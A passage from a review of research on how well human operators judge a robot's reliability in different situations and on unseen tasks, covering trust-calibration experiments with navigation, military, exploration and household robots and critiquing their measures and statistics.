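Operators cannot respond to a robot's mistakes unless they recognise them. Mason, Nagabandi and colleagues (2013), in *Trust During Robot-Assisted Navigation*, had 12 people find their way through mazes of one-way arrows taped to the floor. Each person walked beside a small robot and drove it with a gamepad, while a tablet on the robot recommended directions. Participants believed the robot was working out the route, but an experimenter was choosing it.

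The first and last of the four runs followed the shortest route. In the other two, the robot recommended a long route or led the person to a dead end or into a loop before correcting itself. Participants rated their trust after each run and reported how often they had ignored the robot. Trust fell in the two unreliable runs and participants ignored more directions, but neither change was statistically significant. In total, they ignored 38 of 514 directions, or 7 per cent. The figure is low partly because the experimenter adjusted the route whenever someone left it, so one disagreement did not lead to a string of others.

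All but one of the people who met the dead end on their second run followed the robot into it, although Mason and colleagues had expected people to notice the dead end more readily than the long route. The researchers suspect that people judged the advice by whether it took them closer to the centre. The route to the dead end did at first, but the long route led away from the centre, so people looked for short cuts. Another participant gave the robot low ratings for seemingly heading the wrong way when it was recommending the most efficient route.

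If people judge a robot by such a rule, their estimates may differ between situations without matching the real differences. They would overestimate the robot on routes that begin well and end badly, and underestimate it on good routes that begin with a detour. Trust ratings after each run cannot distinguish this mistake from a correct judgement, because both make trust rise and fall. Participants' final trust in the robot also correlated strongly (0.84) with their trust in robots in general, so the ratings partly reflect attitudes that people may have had before the study.

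### A vehicle with three levels of competence

In *Mixed Initiative Team Performance Assessment System (MITPAS) For Training and Operation* (2007), Freedy, De Visser and colleagues studied 12 people aged 18 to 25 who supervised a simulated military ground vehicle. Its mission was to make a route safe by eliminating six attacking enemies. The vehicle could select targets and fire by itself, and the researchers set its competence to low, medium or high. Each participant completed five missions at each level.

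The participants first trained for about an hour and a half, learning to recognise the signs of poor targeting and firing. They could help the vehicle by choosing a target, turning the vehicle to face it, or driving closer to the enemy. The researchers told them to take over only when they thought this would shorten the mission, and recorded mission time, workload, trust and the distance driven under manual control.

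Over the five missions with the low-competence vehicle, participants became faster and reported less workload, and their average trust rose from 58 to 78 out of 100. Trust in the medium- and high-competence vehicles stayed at about 85 and 90. Freedy and colleagues suggest that once an operator knows a vehicle will make mistakes, "he or she trusts it to make those mistakes". On this view, an operator may trust a bad vehicle more as it becomes more predictable, even if his estimate of its reliability does not change.

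But the vehicle's results had also improved, because participants had apparently learned to move it closer to the enemy, where it fired more accurately. Their rising trust may simply reflect the better results. If they did learn to do this, they had also learned something specific about the vehicle, that it needs less help at short range than at long range. Freedy and colleagues did not ask participants to estimate its accuracy at different distances, which would have tested this directly.

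Participants hardly improved with the medium-competence vehicle. Freedy and colleagues explain that people adjust more easily to a vehicle with distinct weaknesses than to one whose behaviour is harder to work out. This fits the rerouting experiment in air traffic management, where people without training struggled to discover when an aid was good. An operator who cannot tell which conditions cause a robot's failures can judge it only by its overall reliability.

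The study also included a rare test of prediction. Partway through a mission, participants answered questions about the current situation and predicted whether the vehicle would kill more enemies in the next minute. About 85 per cent of predictions were correct for the medium and high-competence vehicles, but only about 60 per cent for the low-competence one. The researchers think the low-competence vehicle was harder to predict because it fired less consistently. This seems to conflict with their other explanation, that participants adapted to this vehicle because its behaviour was distinct. Both could be true if people knew that it did badly at long range but could not predict the result of each shot.

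The difference in correct answers may also reflect the vehicle more than the operators' knowledge of it. If a vehicle hits an enemy in 85 per cent of the minutes that researchers ask about, someone who always answers "yes" will be right 85 per cent of the time. The same person will score only 60 per cent with a vehicle that hits an enemy in 60 per cent of those minutes, even though their judgement is no worse. Asking for a probability instead of a "yes" or "no" would help, because researchers could compare it with how often the vehicle succeeded under similar conditions.

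Participants who started with the low-competence vehicle drove the medium- and high-competence vehicles further under manual control than those who started with a better vehicle. This suggests that they applied their estimate of one vehicle to another, but the 12 participants were divided among three starting levels, so each group probably had only about four people.

### Calculating whether an operator takes over often enough

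Freedy and colleagues wanted a measure of trust based on behaviour, so they compared an operator's takeovers with the loss to expect from leaving the robot alone. The calculation begins with one trial, which we can think of as one attempt to hit an enemy. If P is the probability that the robot fails and C is the cost of that failure, the expected loss is P × C. Adding up the expected losses over all *n* trials and dividing by K, the number of times the operator took over, gives the relative expected loss:

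REL = (P₁C₁ + P₂C₂ + … + PₙCₙ) ÷ K

Suppose a vehicle makes six attempts, three at distant enemies and three at near ones. It misses distant enemies 90 per cent of the time and near ones 10 per cent, and each miss loses 100 seconds. The expected loss is 90 seconds for each distant enemy and 10 seconds for each near one, or 300 seconds in all. The relative expected loss is 100 seconds per takeover for an operator who takes over three times and 300 for one who takes over once.

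A high score can therefore mean that the operator relies too much on a poor robot. But the score is hard to interpret alone, because operators of very different robots can get the same score. If a better vehicle has a total expected loss of 50 seconds and its operator takes over once, the score is 50. An operator who takes over from the poor vehicle all six times also scores 50. The score is also undefined for an operator who never takes over, however good or bad the robot is.

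The researchers therefore plotted expected loss against takeovers. They called an operator over-trusting if he seldom took over when expected loss was high, and under-trusting if he often took over when it was low. Properly trusting operators seldom take over when expected loss is low and often do when it is high. An expert's results could show which combinations are appropriate, and a trainer could choose feedback based on how far a trainee's results were from those combinations.

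According to the paper, however, the expected loss on the graph comes from the formula that divides by the number of takeovers, so an operator who takes over more often lowers the loss that his takeovers are compared with. A careful operator of a poor vehicle could therefore look under-trusting. Plotting the total expected loss before the division would avoid this. Freedy and colleagues tried the method on only one person, over a wide range of competence levels, and did no statistical analysis, so the three groups of results on their graph illustrate the idea but don't test it.

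A bigger problem with situational specificity is that the score depends on how often an operator takes over but not on when. In the example with six enemies, an operator who takes over for the three distant ones and an operator who takes over for the three near ones would both score 100. If their takeovers always succeed, the robot's expected loss is 30 seconds with the first operator and 270 seconds with the second.

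We could correct this by adding up the expected loss only for the attempts that the operator left to the robot, then subtracting the lowest loss possible with the same number of takeovers. The operator who took over for the distant enemies would have no excess loss, while the other would have an excess of 240 seconds. This score would measure how well operators chose when to take over, which is still their behaviour rather than their beliefs about the robot.

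### Different terrain, different interventions

Off-road driving offers natural situations to compare because terrain can affect how well a vehicle drives itself. In *Operator Interventions in Autonomous Off-Road Driving*, Scholtz, Antonishek and Young (2004) took part in a field study in arid and wooded terrain. They compared the number and type of interventions operators made in each terrain, and analysed how long operators needed to gain situation awareness.

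Counting interventions by terrain is better than counting them overall, but a difference in the counts does not necessarily mean that operators know where the vehicle is unreliable. Suppose it gets stuck 20 times in the woods and twice in the desert. An operator who intervenes only after it gets stuck will intervene ten times as often in the woods, even if he expects it to be equally reliable in both. To infer what he expected, a researcher would have to know whether he watched the vehicle more closely in the woods or acted before it got stuck.

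The time operators need to gain situation awareness can also affect their interventions. An operator who looks up from another task and sees only trees may need longer to work out where the vehicle is and what has blocked it. He may intervene late because of the view rather than a mistaken belief about how the vehicle copes with woodland. Scholtz and colleagues' separate analysis of this time is therefore useful, but neither of their measures records how reliable operators think the vehicle is in each terrain.

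### Experts and novices watching the same robot

Participants in an experiment on underground exploration had to decide whether a stopped robot would free itself, as the hospital operator does at the lift. For *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) recruited 27 staff and doctoral students from CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, and Monash University. Eleven were novices, 11 had some knowledge of robotics or AI, and five were experienced operators. Each watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnel systems and could help it once in each by setting a waypoint, a place for it to drive to.

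The researchers had recorded the robot's movements in advance, so all participants saw the same behaviour until they intervened. In each tunnel system, the robot overcame some delays and then had a failure it needed help with, such as getting stuck in a narrow passage or at an obstacle after a slope. The simulation stopped when the participant set a waypoint. The researchers later resumed it from that point to measure how much of the tunnels the robot would have covered.

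Novices intervened earlier than intermediate and experienced operators, who usually waited until the robot was closer to the planned failure. The robot covered more ground after interventions by these two groups than after those by novices or with no help. It did not do significantly better with novices' help than alone. Experienced operators tended to direct the robot away from where it had failed, while less experienced operators often pointed it in an unhelpful direction. In one tunnel system, these operators sent it into a narrow passage without recognising the danger.

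These differences are less certain than they appear from the paper's statistics. Each person contributed four interventions, but the tests appear to treat all 108 as if each came from a different person. Four interventions by one cautious novice are weaker evidence about novices than one intervention by each of four novices. There were also only five experienced operators, so one or two unusual people could have changed that group's average considerably.

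The timing fits the idea that experienced operators have more specific knowledge of when a robot will recover. One intermediate participant described waiting 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. This belief is about a particular kind of stop, as situational specificity requires. But a novice who expects the robot to fail everywhere would also intervene early, just as a person who trusts it everywhere would intervene late. Since the robot eventually needed help in every tunnel system, waiting tended to be a good policy even for operators who couldn't tell one kind of stop from another.

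The results from the third tunnel system show that operators need to do more than wait for the robot to get stuck. The robot had little trouble there until late in the mission, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter new one. Because it was still moving, it didn't show the usual signs of failure, and only a few participants noticed and corrected the mistake. On average, the robot covered more ground without human help. Jiang and colleagues say that an earlier study of search-and-rescue robots by Robinson and colleagues (2022) also found that intervention was sometimes unnecessary or harmful, even though all the operators in that study were experts.

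Participants' confidence did not reliably reflect how well they did. On a scale from 1 to 10, average confidence in their interventions was 7.0 for novices, 4.2 for the intermediate group and 6.8 for experienced operators. Jiang and colleagues suggest that novices may overestimate themselves and that people with some experience know more about their limitations. Only 19 of the 27 participants provided ratings. The published averages and standard deviations imply a test statistic of about 9 instead of the reported 23, though the difference between the groups would still be significant.

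These ratings measure participants' confidence in their own decisions, not their estimates of the robot's reliability. The recordings would make such estimates easy to collect. Researchers could pause a recording at each delay and ask participants how likely the robot was to free itself within a minute. They could then run the simulator many times from the same point to find out how often it does. An operator with high situational specificity would give higher estimates for delays that the robot usually overcomes than for those where it usually stays stuck. Most participants preferred the robot to ask for help itself, which would relieve them of part of this judgement.

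### Tools, teammates and threat reports

People may expect different things from a robot depending on whether they see it as an advanced tool or a teammate. They will judge a tool by whether it works reliably, but they may also expect a teammate to understand people and support its human partner. These are mental models of the robot in general, but they could affect the situations in which a person trusts it. For example, a person with a tool model might trust a robot to detect chemicals but not to recognise hostile intentions.

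Matthews and colleagues tested this idea in 2019 with written descriptions of security robots. People trusted the robots more when the robots made physical measurements than when they drew conclusions about human emotions or intentions. In a follow-up experiment, published in 2022, 118 psychology students explored a simulated town with a robot partner they could not see. At each of 24 scenes, a text message reported whether the robot had classified the area as safe or threatening, and why. Half of the students received explanations based on physical evidence, such as chemicals or a weapon shape in an X-ray image, and the other half received explanations based on psychological evidence, such as stressed breathing.

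The scenes varied in visible signs of danger, such as broken windows, abandoned bags and angry people. The robot called seven of the eight calmest scenes safe and seven of the eight most dangerous-looking ones threatening. Of the eight in between, it called four safe and four threatening. After each scene, students rated how dangerous it was, how confident they were in the robot's assessment, and how likely they were to act on its recommendation.

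Contrary to the researchers' expectation, average trust did not differ significantly between the physical and psychological explanations. Students had also rated beforehand, from written scenarios, how confident they were in a robot's psychological judgements. These ratings correlated more strongly with trust in the group given psychological explanations (0.42) than in the group given physical ones (−0.10). The researchers interpret this as a sign that the psychological explanations had activated a teammate model.

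The evidence for two separate models is mixed. Confidence in robots that make physical measurements also predicted trust better in the psychological group (0.45) than in the physical one (0.11). The distinction between tools and teammates does not explain this result. The explanations also had only a moderate effect on what students thought the robot was doing. When students rated how far it was making psychological judgements on a five-point scale, the psychological group averaged 3.24 and the physical group 2.81.

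Trust depended much more on what the students saw for themselves. It was about 4 out of 5 when the robot's report matched the visible danger and about 2.5 when it did not. Their trust was therefore specific to the scene, but the experiment cannot show whether it was justified. The students received no feedback on the robot's accuracy, and they rated its reports against the appearance of each scene rather than a known rate of correct reports. A robot that only described the broken windows would have earned high trust without telling the students anything they could not see.

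Trust can also differ between scenes even when a person believes the robot is equally reliable in all of them. Suppose the robot reports correctly 90 per cent of the time, whether or not there is a threat, and 10 per cent of calm-looking streets contain one. In 1,000 such streets, it will correctly report 90 threats and raise 90 false alarms, so its threat reports are right only half the time. It will also correctly call 810 streets safe and miss 10 threats, so its reports that a street is safe are right about 99 per cent of the time.

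A student who knew all this should be much less confident in the reports of threats, while still estimating the robot's reliability in calm streets at 90 per cent. The researchers likewise describe the students' ratings as broadly consistent with weighing the report against what they could see. To measure situational specificity, the researchers would have had to ask students how often the robot is right in calm streets and how often in dangerous-looking ones, and ask separately how likely it was to be right this time.

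## Can people judge a robot at tasks they have not seen it do?

An operator who has watched a robot work can estimate its reliability in each situation by remembering how often it succeeded there, but he has no such memories for a new task. Suppose a hospital's delivery robot completes 95 per cent of its medicine trips to the wards and 60 per cent of its linen trips to the basement, and the pharmacy wants it to take medicines to a basement clinic. An operator who thinks the load matters will expect it to succeed about 95 per cent of the time, and one who thinks the route matters will expect about 60. Both remember the earlier trips correctly, but they disagree about which old task the new one resembles.

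To choose correctly, the operator has to know what makes a task hard for the robot, which may differ from what makes it hard for a person. *The Imitator Game* (2026) tests how well robots imitate tasks that people demonstrate. When hanging a cup on a rack, the robots often grasped the cup but failed to lift it high enough or line it up with the rack. When discarding food waste, they sometimes picked up the food and never let go. People let go of things without thinking, so someone who saw the robot grasp the food would probably expect it to finish the task.

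Robots that learn from data are especially likely to surprise people in this way. According to *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (2024), we can expect a system that learns statistically to generalise only within the areas its data cover. Outside those areas, its behaviour can differ greatly from what people expect.

Two studies of AI systems without bodies suggest how people misjudge abilities they have not seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) showed people answers from humans and language models, without saying which were which, and asked how well the same source would answer other questions. People's more confident judgements of the humans were more accurate, but their confidence was a less clear guide to how the language models performed. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI agent's different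 abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. If operators assume the same about robots, they will overestimate how well a robot does new tasks when it has done well at the ones they have seen.

### How trust spreads between tasks

*Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments, with 32 people, on how far trust in a robot at one task carries over to others. One experiment used a real robot doing household chores, and the other used a self-driving car in virtual reality. The household tasks involved either picking up and placing objects or moving around a room. Participants sorted 12 tasks by category and difficulty, and rated from 1 to 7 how far they trusted the robot to do three of them. They then watched it either succeed or fail at two tasks in one category, and rated the three again.

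In the household experiment, people's trust in the robot on an unseen task differed from their trust on a task they had watched by 0.28 points if the two tasks were in the same category, and by 1.78 points if they were not. After a success, trust also carried over more to easier tasks than to harder ones. In the driving experiment, the average gap was 1.25 points for easier tasks and 2.43 for harder ones. The paper reports the same pattern for the household robot, although it prints the two household averages in the opposite order.

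Participants also filled in a general questionnaire about their trust in the robot. Their answers correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with their trust in tasks of the same category and difficulty as those they had watched, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with their trust in tasks of the other category. A general rating therefore accounts for about a quarter to a third of the variation in trust in those tasks.

These participants clearly distinguished between tasks, but the experiment cannot show whether they did so correctly. The researchers had programmed both a success and a failure for every task, so the robot had no actual reliability to compare with the ratings. One participant trusted the robot to pick up a can of chips because it was similar in shape to a soda bottle the robot had already handled, but that reasoning is sound only if shape determines whether the robot succeeds.

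Soh and colleagues used the ratings to build models that predict how much a person will trust a robot at an unseen task. Like Itoh and Tanaka's model, theirs treat trust as a function with a different value for each task. We can picture a map on which every task is a point and similar tasks lie close together. When the robot succeeds at one task, trust rises at that point and, by smaller amounts, at the points around it. A failure lowers trust in the same way. In one version, the similarity of two tasks is

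similarity = exp(−*d*²)

where *d* is the distance between them on the map. The similarity is 1 for identical tasks, about 0.37 for tasks one unit apart and about 0.02 for tasks two units apart, so watching one task has almost no effect on trust in distant ones. The model learns where to place each task from the words that describe it and from the participants' ratings. Some versions also start with lower trust in tasks that people consider hard, which helps to explain why a success carries over more easily to easier ones.

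To test the models, the researchers left out each task in turn and used people's trust in the robot on the other tasks to predict their trust on that one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best model was off by about 0.16 on average in both experiments. A model that used a single level of trust for all tasks was off by 0.20 in the household experiment and 0.22 in the driving one. The best model's error is still about one point on the original seven-point scale.

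The paper also gives an example of how such a map can go wrong. After the robot had avoided obstacles successfully but failed to pick up a lemon, the model predicted trust of 0.86 for "Go to the table" and 0.61 for "Pick up a banana". These predictions seem sensible, but the model also predicted trust of 0.83 for "Navigate to the moon", because the wording resembles that of the other navigation tasks.

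No operator would make that mistake, but an operator could make a similar one by grouping tasks by features that don't affect the robot. This model, like Itoh and Tanaka's, describes only the person's trust, so it can't be used to detect such a mistake.

### Beliefs about capability and intention

A new task may also require the robot to choose between goals, so the operator has to predict what it will choose as well as whether it will succeed. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, studied people's beliefs about both in an online game with 400 participants and a simulated drone. They told half the participants that the drone was a robot and the other half that another player was steering it, but software always controlled it.

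In each of five search scenarios, the drone could photograph targets at one of two places, which differed in weather and number of targets. Participants said where they would send the drone, then predicted where it would go and whether it would succeed. They could let it choose or give up three points to steer it themselves, and afterwards they saw the result.

Each participant dealt with one of four kinds of drone. The more capable drones succeeded every time in clear weather, 83 per cent of the time in rain and 66 per cent in thunderstorms. The less capable ones succeeded 66 per cent of the time in clear weather and never in rain or thunderstorms. Within each level of capability, one drone avoided risk and the other accepted a risk of failure in order to reach more targets.

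Participants then made the same decisions in three scenarios for each of two new tasks, without seeing any results. Mapping, like searching, needed the capability to take photographs in various weather conditions, but the choice was between covering a wide area roughly and a small one accurately. Fire-fighting, like searching, involved a choice between risk and caution, but the drone had to drop water or chemicals on fires.

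The participants who believed they were working with a robot learned a good deal about it. At the end, between 53 and 70 per cent of them, depending on the drone, picked the correct description from four options. Their ratings of its capability, on a 100-point scale, changed by an average of 14 points between searching and mapping, and by 17 between searching and fire-fighting. Their ratings of its willingness to take risks changed by 22 points for mapping and 16 for fire-fighting.

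Xie and colleagues conclude that people separately carry over their beliefs about a robot's capability and its intention to new tasks. Both differences are statistically significant and in the direction they predicted, but the difference for capability is only 3 points. Participants had never seen the drone fight a fire, yet their ratings of its capability changed almost as little for fire-fighting as for mapping. Similarly, people expect an AI agent that is good at one task to be good at others.

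Participants were more likely to hand over control to the drone if they thought it was capable. According to the published coefficients, a 25-point rise in perceived capability multiplies the odds of handing over control by about 1.3. The effect of the drone's perceived willingness to take risks depended on what participants would have done themselves. A 25-point rise multiplies the odds by about 1.7 for someone who prefers the riskier option, and reduces them by about a third for someone who prefers the safer one. The analysis pools the search task with the two new ones, so these figures are not specific to unseen tasks.

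A decision to take over is therefore a poor measure of perceived reliability when the robot sets its own goals. A participant might expect the drone to succeed and still take control because he would rather send it elsewhere. Trust ratings were also an unreliable substitute for decisions. People who believed they had a human partner reported more trust than those who believed they had a robot, but did not hand over control significantly more often. Because the new tasks had no results, the researchers could not check whether anyone had judged the drone correctly.

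### Judging a robot from its past results

Operators will face this problem more often with robot foundation models. Each is a single model that learns from many different tasks and then controls a robot according to instructions, usually in ordinary language. Users can therefore ask the robot to do tasks that nobody has tested. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied how people without robotics training interpret the results that researchers publish about these models.

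The researchers collected 16 kitchen tasks, with their success rates and videos, from published evaluations of three models. The rates ranged from 20 per cent for pushing down a toaster lever to 100 per cent for wiping a cutting board, and averaged about 66 per cent. They recruited 112 people online and excluded 11 who did not finish or repeatedly failed attention checks.

For each task, participants saw the request, a picture of the robot before it started, and up to four kinds of information. The examples below are for moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator door.

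| Information | Example | Participants who found this kind useful |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's estimated success rate | 1 in 5, or 20% | 79% |
| Robot's estimate of how it may fail | Attempting to pick up the wrong object | 63% |
| Success rate on a similar task | 4 in 5, or 80% | 84% |
| Past failure on a similar task | Grasping a can, then halting | 71% |

Every participant saw all 16 combinations, from no information to all four kinds, each with a different task. After rating their confidence and comfort, they watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing. The researchers chose the outcome at random, using the robot's real success rate as the probability of success. The researchers also took the robot's "estimates" from its real results, so they were better than a robot could normally provide for a task it had never tried.

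People who saw more kinds of information tended to agree more strongly that they had enough to assess the robot (a correlation of 0.27), and success rates had clearly larger effects on this than descriptions of failures. But extra information by itself did little to make people comfortable with the robot doing the task at home. The amount of information explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in comfort, while how high the success rate was explained 26 per cent.

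Participants also said what else they wanted to know. Thirty-eight asked for more of the same kinds of information, and 31 mentioned the nature or difficulty of the task. Others asked how strong or fast the robot was, how it coped with a different environment, and how bad a failure could be. Thirteen wanted the robot's actual results on the requested task and eight wanted to watch it try repeatedly, which would give them the direct evidence that people lack when a task is new.

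In a smaller study, 14 people watched a robot arm put soup cans on a shelf in a university lobby. Most of them again found every kind of information useful. They also raised practical matters, such as how much space the robot needed and whether a dropped can would damage a tiled floor. The arm used a model trained for this one task instead of a foundation model, and the participants did not predict how well it would do other tasks.

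### Did the information help people predict?

In the online study, Sheidlower and colleagues measured participants' confidence, comfort and sense of having enough information, but did not ask them to estimate a success rate or say outright whether the robot would succeed. Instead, they derived predictions from responses to the statement "I am confident the robot will be able to successfully perform this task". They counted agreement as a prediction of success and every other answer, including "neutral", as a prediction of failure.

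By this measure, only the robot's estimated success rate significantly improved people's predictions, and with it they were right 61.9 per cent of the time. They would have done better by always expecting success, which would have been right about 66 per cent of the time, the average success rate. Expecting success whenever the estimate was above 50 per cent would have been right about 76 per cent of the time. Part of the shortfall may come from the scoring, since a person who thinks success only slightly more likely than failure might reasonably answer "neutral".

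The success rate on a similar task did not significantly improve predictions, although 84 per cent of participants found it useful. The published rates suggest this was because the similar task's rate was a poor estimate. Three members of the researchers' laboratory had chosen the most similar task for each of the 16 by comparing the skills required. Using that task's success rate as the estimate gives an average error of 30 percentage points, while guessing 66 per cent for every task gives an average error of 19 points.

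For example, the model moved the tea bottle in only one of five attempts, although it succeeded in four of five at the most similar task, moving a can of soup to the refrigerator. The movements are much alike, and the participant in Soh and colleagues' experiment who compared a can with a bottle would probably have expected similar results. But according to the description of the failure with the tea, the robot went for the wrong object, so it may have had trouble recognising the bottle.

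Some of this error is due to chance, because most of the success rates come from only five attempts. Even if the model were equally good with soup and tea, its five successes in ten attempts would be split this unevenly about one time in five. Some pairs of similar tasks also came from different models. Nineteen participants said that the value of such information depended on how similar the tasks were, and one said they would "disregard the information and just use my gut" if the tasks were not similar.

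### Predictions checked against the robot's behaviour

In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025), thirty-nine people watched two simulated robots move around a grid and then predicted the robots' routes in new layouts. One robot delivered packages and avoided mud, and the other could pick up a skateboard to travel with a smaller penalty. Coloured shapes replaced the mud and other features, so participants had to learn from each robot's behaviour how these features affected its route. Narayan marked each predicted route as right or wrong and used the robot's scoring rules to calculate how much worse it was than the actual route.

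Participants predicted the delivery robot better than the skateboard robot, whose costs and rewards were more closely balanced. Asking them to explain their predictions or correct a wrong route made no significant difference. Those who reasoned about costs and rewards generally did better than those who copied earlier routes or restated the goal, but only two people mainly copied. The hospital operator can predict a stop at the lift from memory alone, but predicting the route in a new layout requires some idea of why the robot chooses one route over another. The experiment tested only predictions of what a robot would do, and these robots always took the best route by their own rules. A learned robot may also fail at what it attempts, for example by dropping a cup it reaches for.

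Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, compared what 150 people meant to teach a virtual robot with what it learned. If someone meant to teach it about shapes and colours and it learned only about colours, the paper gives a mismatch score of 0.5. The printed formula would give zero for this example, because it divides by the number of things the robot learned instead of the number the person meant to teach. The score doesn't quite test prediction, since a teacher can intend a robot to learn something without expecting it to.

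*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) used a video-generating model, rather than people, to predict how well a robot with a learned policy would perform after various changes to its usual conditions. The predictions correlated at 0.86 with the real success rates and ranked the changes accurately by difficulty, but they were too low overall. The model therefore predicted well where the robot would do worse, which is the main part of situational specificity, but its perceptual accuracy was poor.

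*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) made a similar comparison for six general-purpose robot models, each tested in the same 90 sessions, and found a correlation of 0.983. This shows that the predictions distinguish better robots from worse ones (resolution), but not whether they identify the sessions in which each robot fails. The predictor also received the sequence of actions each robot would take, which an operator does not have when deciding whether to hand over a new task.

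Researchers could run the same test on people with the material Sheidlower and colleagues collected, by asking them to estimate a robot's success rate, as a percentage, on each of the 16 tasks before showing them any results. They would first need to run the robots more times. A success rate of 66 per cent from five attempts has a standard error of about 21 points, so even a person who knew the robot perfectly would appear to make large mistakes. With 100 attempts per task, the standard error would fall to about 5 points.

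## What makes operators' judgements more accurate or more specific?

An operator can use a robot's overall success rate to correct his overall estimate, but he needs information about particular conditions to learn where the robot does better or worse. In the paved-ground example, operator C estimated the robot's reliability at 65 per cent on paved ground and 15 per cent in vegetation, and so never used it. If he learns that the true overall figure is 80 per cent, 25 points above his own, he may raise both estimates by 25 points. They would then be correct, at 90 and 40 per cent, and the share of work that succeeds would rise from 70 to 86 per cent.

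The same figure does not help operator A, who already believes the robot is 80 per cent reliable everywhere. It could worsen the performance of operator B, who estimated 80 per cent on paved ground and 30 per cent in vegetation. If he takes the figure to apply to both kinds of ground, he will stop taking over in vegetation, and the share of work that succeeds will fall from 86 to 80 per cent.

Operator A needs to learn that the robot succeeds only 40 per cent of the time in vegetation. He will then take over there and reach 86 per cent, but his perceptual accuracy will get worse if he leaves his estimate for paved ground at 80 per cent. His average estimate will fall to 72 per cent, although the robot's overall reliability is still 80. A researcher who measured only the overall estimate would conclude that the information had misled the operator.

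Operators can get information about conditions before the robot starts or while it works. Masalonis's air traffic controllers and the volunteers who rerouted flights got this information beforehand, and their trust or ratings then differed more between situations. A display can give operators a new figure for each case while the robot works. They may then choose well without learning anything they could use if the display failed, so good choices made with a display are weak evidence of a better mental model.

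### A fixed figure or changing confidence

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) compared these two kinds of information directly. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator, using a neural-network aid for detecting and handling ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half saw the aid's confidence in its own performance, which changed continually during the flight.

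The pilots who saw the changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it did not work. Both results fit the idea that these pilots could better judge when to believe the aid, but the results measure performance and choice, not the pilots' estimates for each kind of approach.

McGuirl and Sarter asked pilots to estimate the aid's overall accuracy. Surprisingly, pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence estimated it more precisely than pilots who had been told the overall figure. Perhaps pilots who knew only that figure stopped believing it after a few conspicuous failures, while those who saw low confidence before a failure had less reason to lower their opinion of the aid in general. Whatever the reason, an operator who has been told the correct figure may no longer believe it after two dozen flights.

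A robot can also report its confidence once, before it sets off. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), 155 people guided a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters, which ended the task, and debris, which could knock the robot off course. They could switch at any time between steering the robot themselves and letting it drive. For each map, the researchers ran 100 simulations in advance and turned the results into a statement such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal", with five levels of confidence from "very bad" to "very good". Each participant did some tasks with these reports and some without.

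Teams failed significantly less often with these reports than without any. The paper calls the effect moderate, but the published test statistic implies a weaker one. Participants also gave up on more tasks, perhaps because they took a report of bad confidence to mean that a map was too hard.

Conlon and colleagues measured how people divided the driving by counting moves:

control proportion = (robot's moves − person's moves) ÷ (robot's moves + person's moves)

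The score for how the robot and the person share the driving runs from −1, when the person does all of it, to 1, when the robot does. If the robot makes 30 moves and the person 10, the score is 0.5. Participants let the robot do less of the driving when its reported confidence was bad or very bad than when it was fair or better.

The pay gave participants a reason to start taking over at about that point. They lost five points for a crash and a tenth of a point for each move they made by hand, so they would lose three points by steering the robot along a 30-move route. For a participant who never crashed while steering, taking over was worthwhile only if the robot had more than a 60 per cent chance of crashing. "Fair" meant an even chance of meeting expectations, so a crash was not quite likely enough to justify taking over.

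The reports did not significantly increase people's trust in the robot's reliability or capability, but better driving raised both ratings by about one standard deviation. People's overall opinion therefore seems to have come from watching the robot drive, while their choices on each map followed the report. This is roughly what we would expect if information about conditions changes how specific people's judgements are to the situation, while experience shapes their overall judgement.

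However, some participants received randomly chosen reports, and people tended to follow those too. Even the informed reports may have been wrong for some robots. Half of the participants had a robot that made random moves about half the time, but the paper describes simulations of a robot that always followed its proper driving policy. Reports from such simulations would correctly identify the harder maps but overestimate how well those robots would do on every map. A robot's self-assessment, like an operator's, can therefore have good specificity but poor overall accuracy.

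### Learning what stated confidence means

People could correct for misleading reports if they learned how the stated confidence relates to actual success. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this in *Learning to Trust*, using a decision aid rather than a robot. Two hundred people watched moving dots for a second, then saw the aid's answer about which colour had more dots, with its confidence as a percentage. They had to say whether the aid was right, and found out immediately. The aid was right half the time, and because there were equal numbers of dots of each colour, its confidence was the only clue.

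For some participants, the aid was usually right when its confidence was above 50 per cent. Others had an overconfident aid, which was usually right only when its confidence was above about 75 per cent, or an underconfident one, which was usually right as long as its confidence was above about 25 per cent. In the last condition the relationship was reversed, so the aid was usually wrong when its confidence was high.

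| Aid's confidence | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for an overconfident or underconfident aid about as well as they learned to use the standard one. With the reversed aid, they began below the 50 per cent accuracy expected from guessing, because they took its confidence at face value. Many later improved, but 44 per cent still got no more than 60 per cent of their judgements right in the last 20 trials. In each of the other conditions, fewer than 15 per cent of people did so badly.

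Li and Steyvers describe what people learned with a formula. If *c* is the aid's stated confidence and *v* is how likely the person thinks it is to be right, then

log(*v* ÷ (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*))

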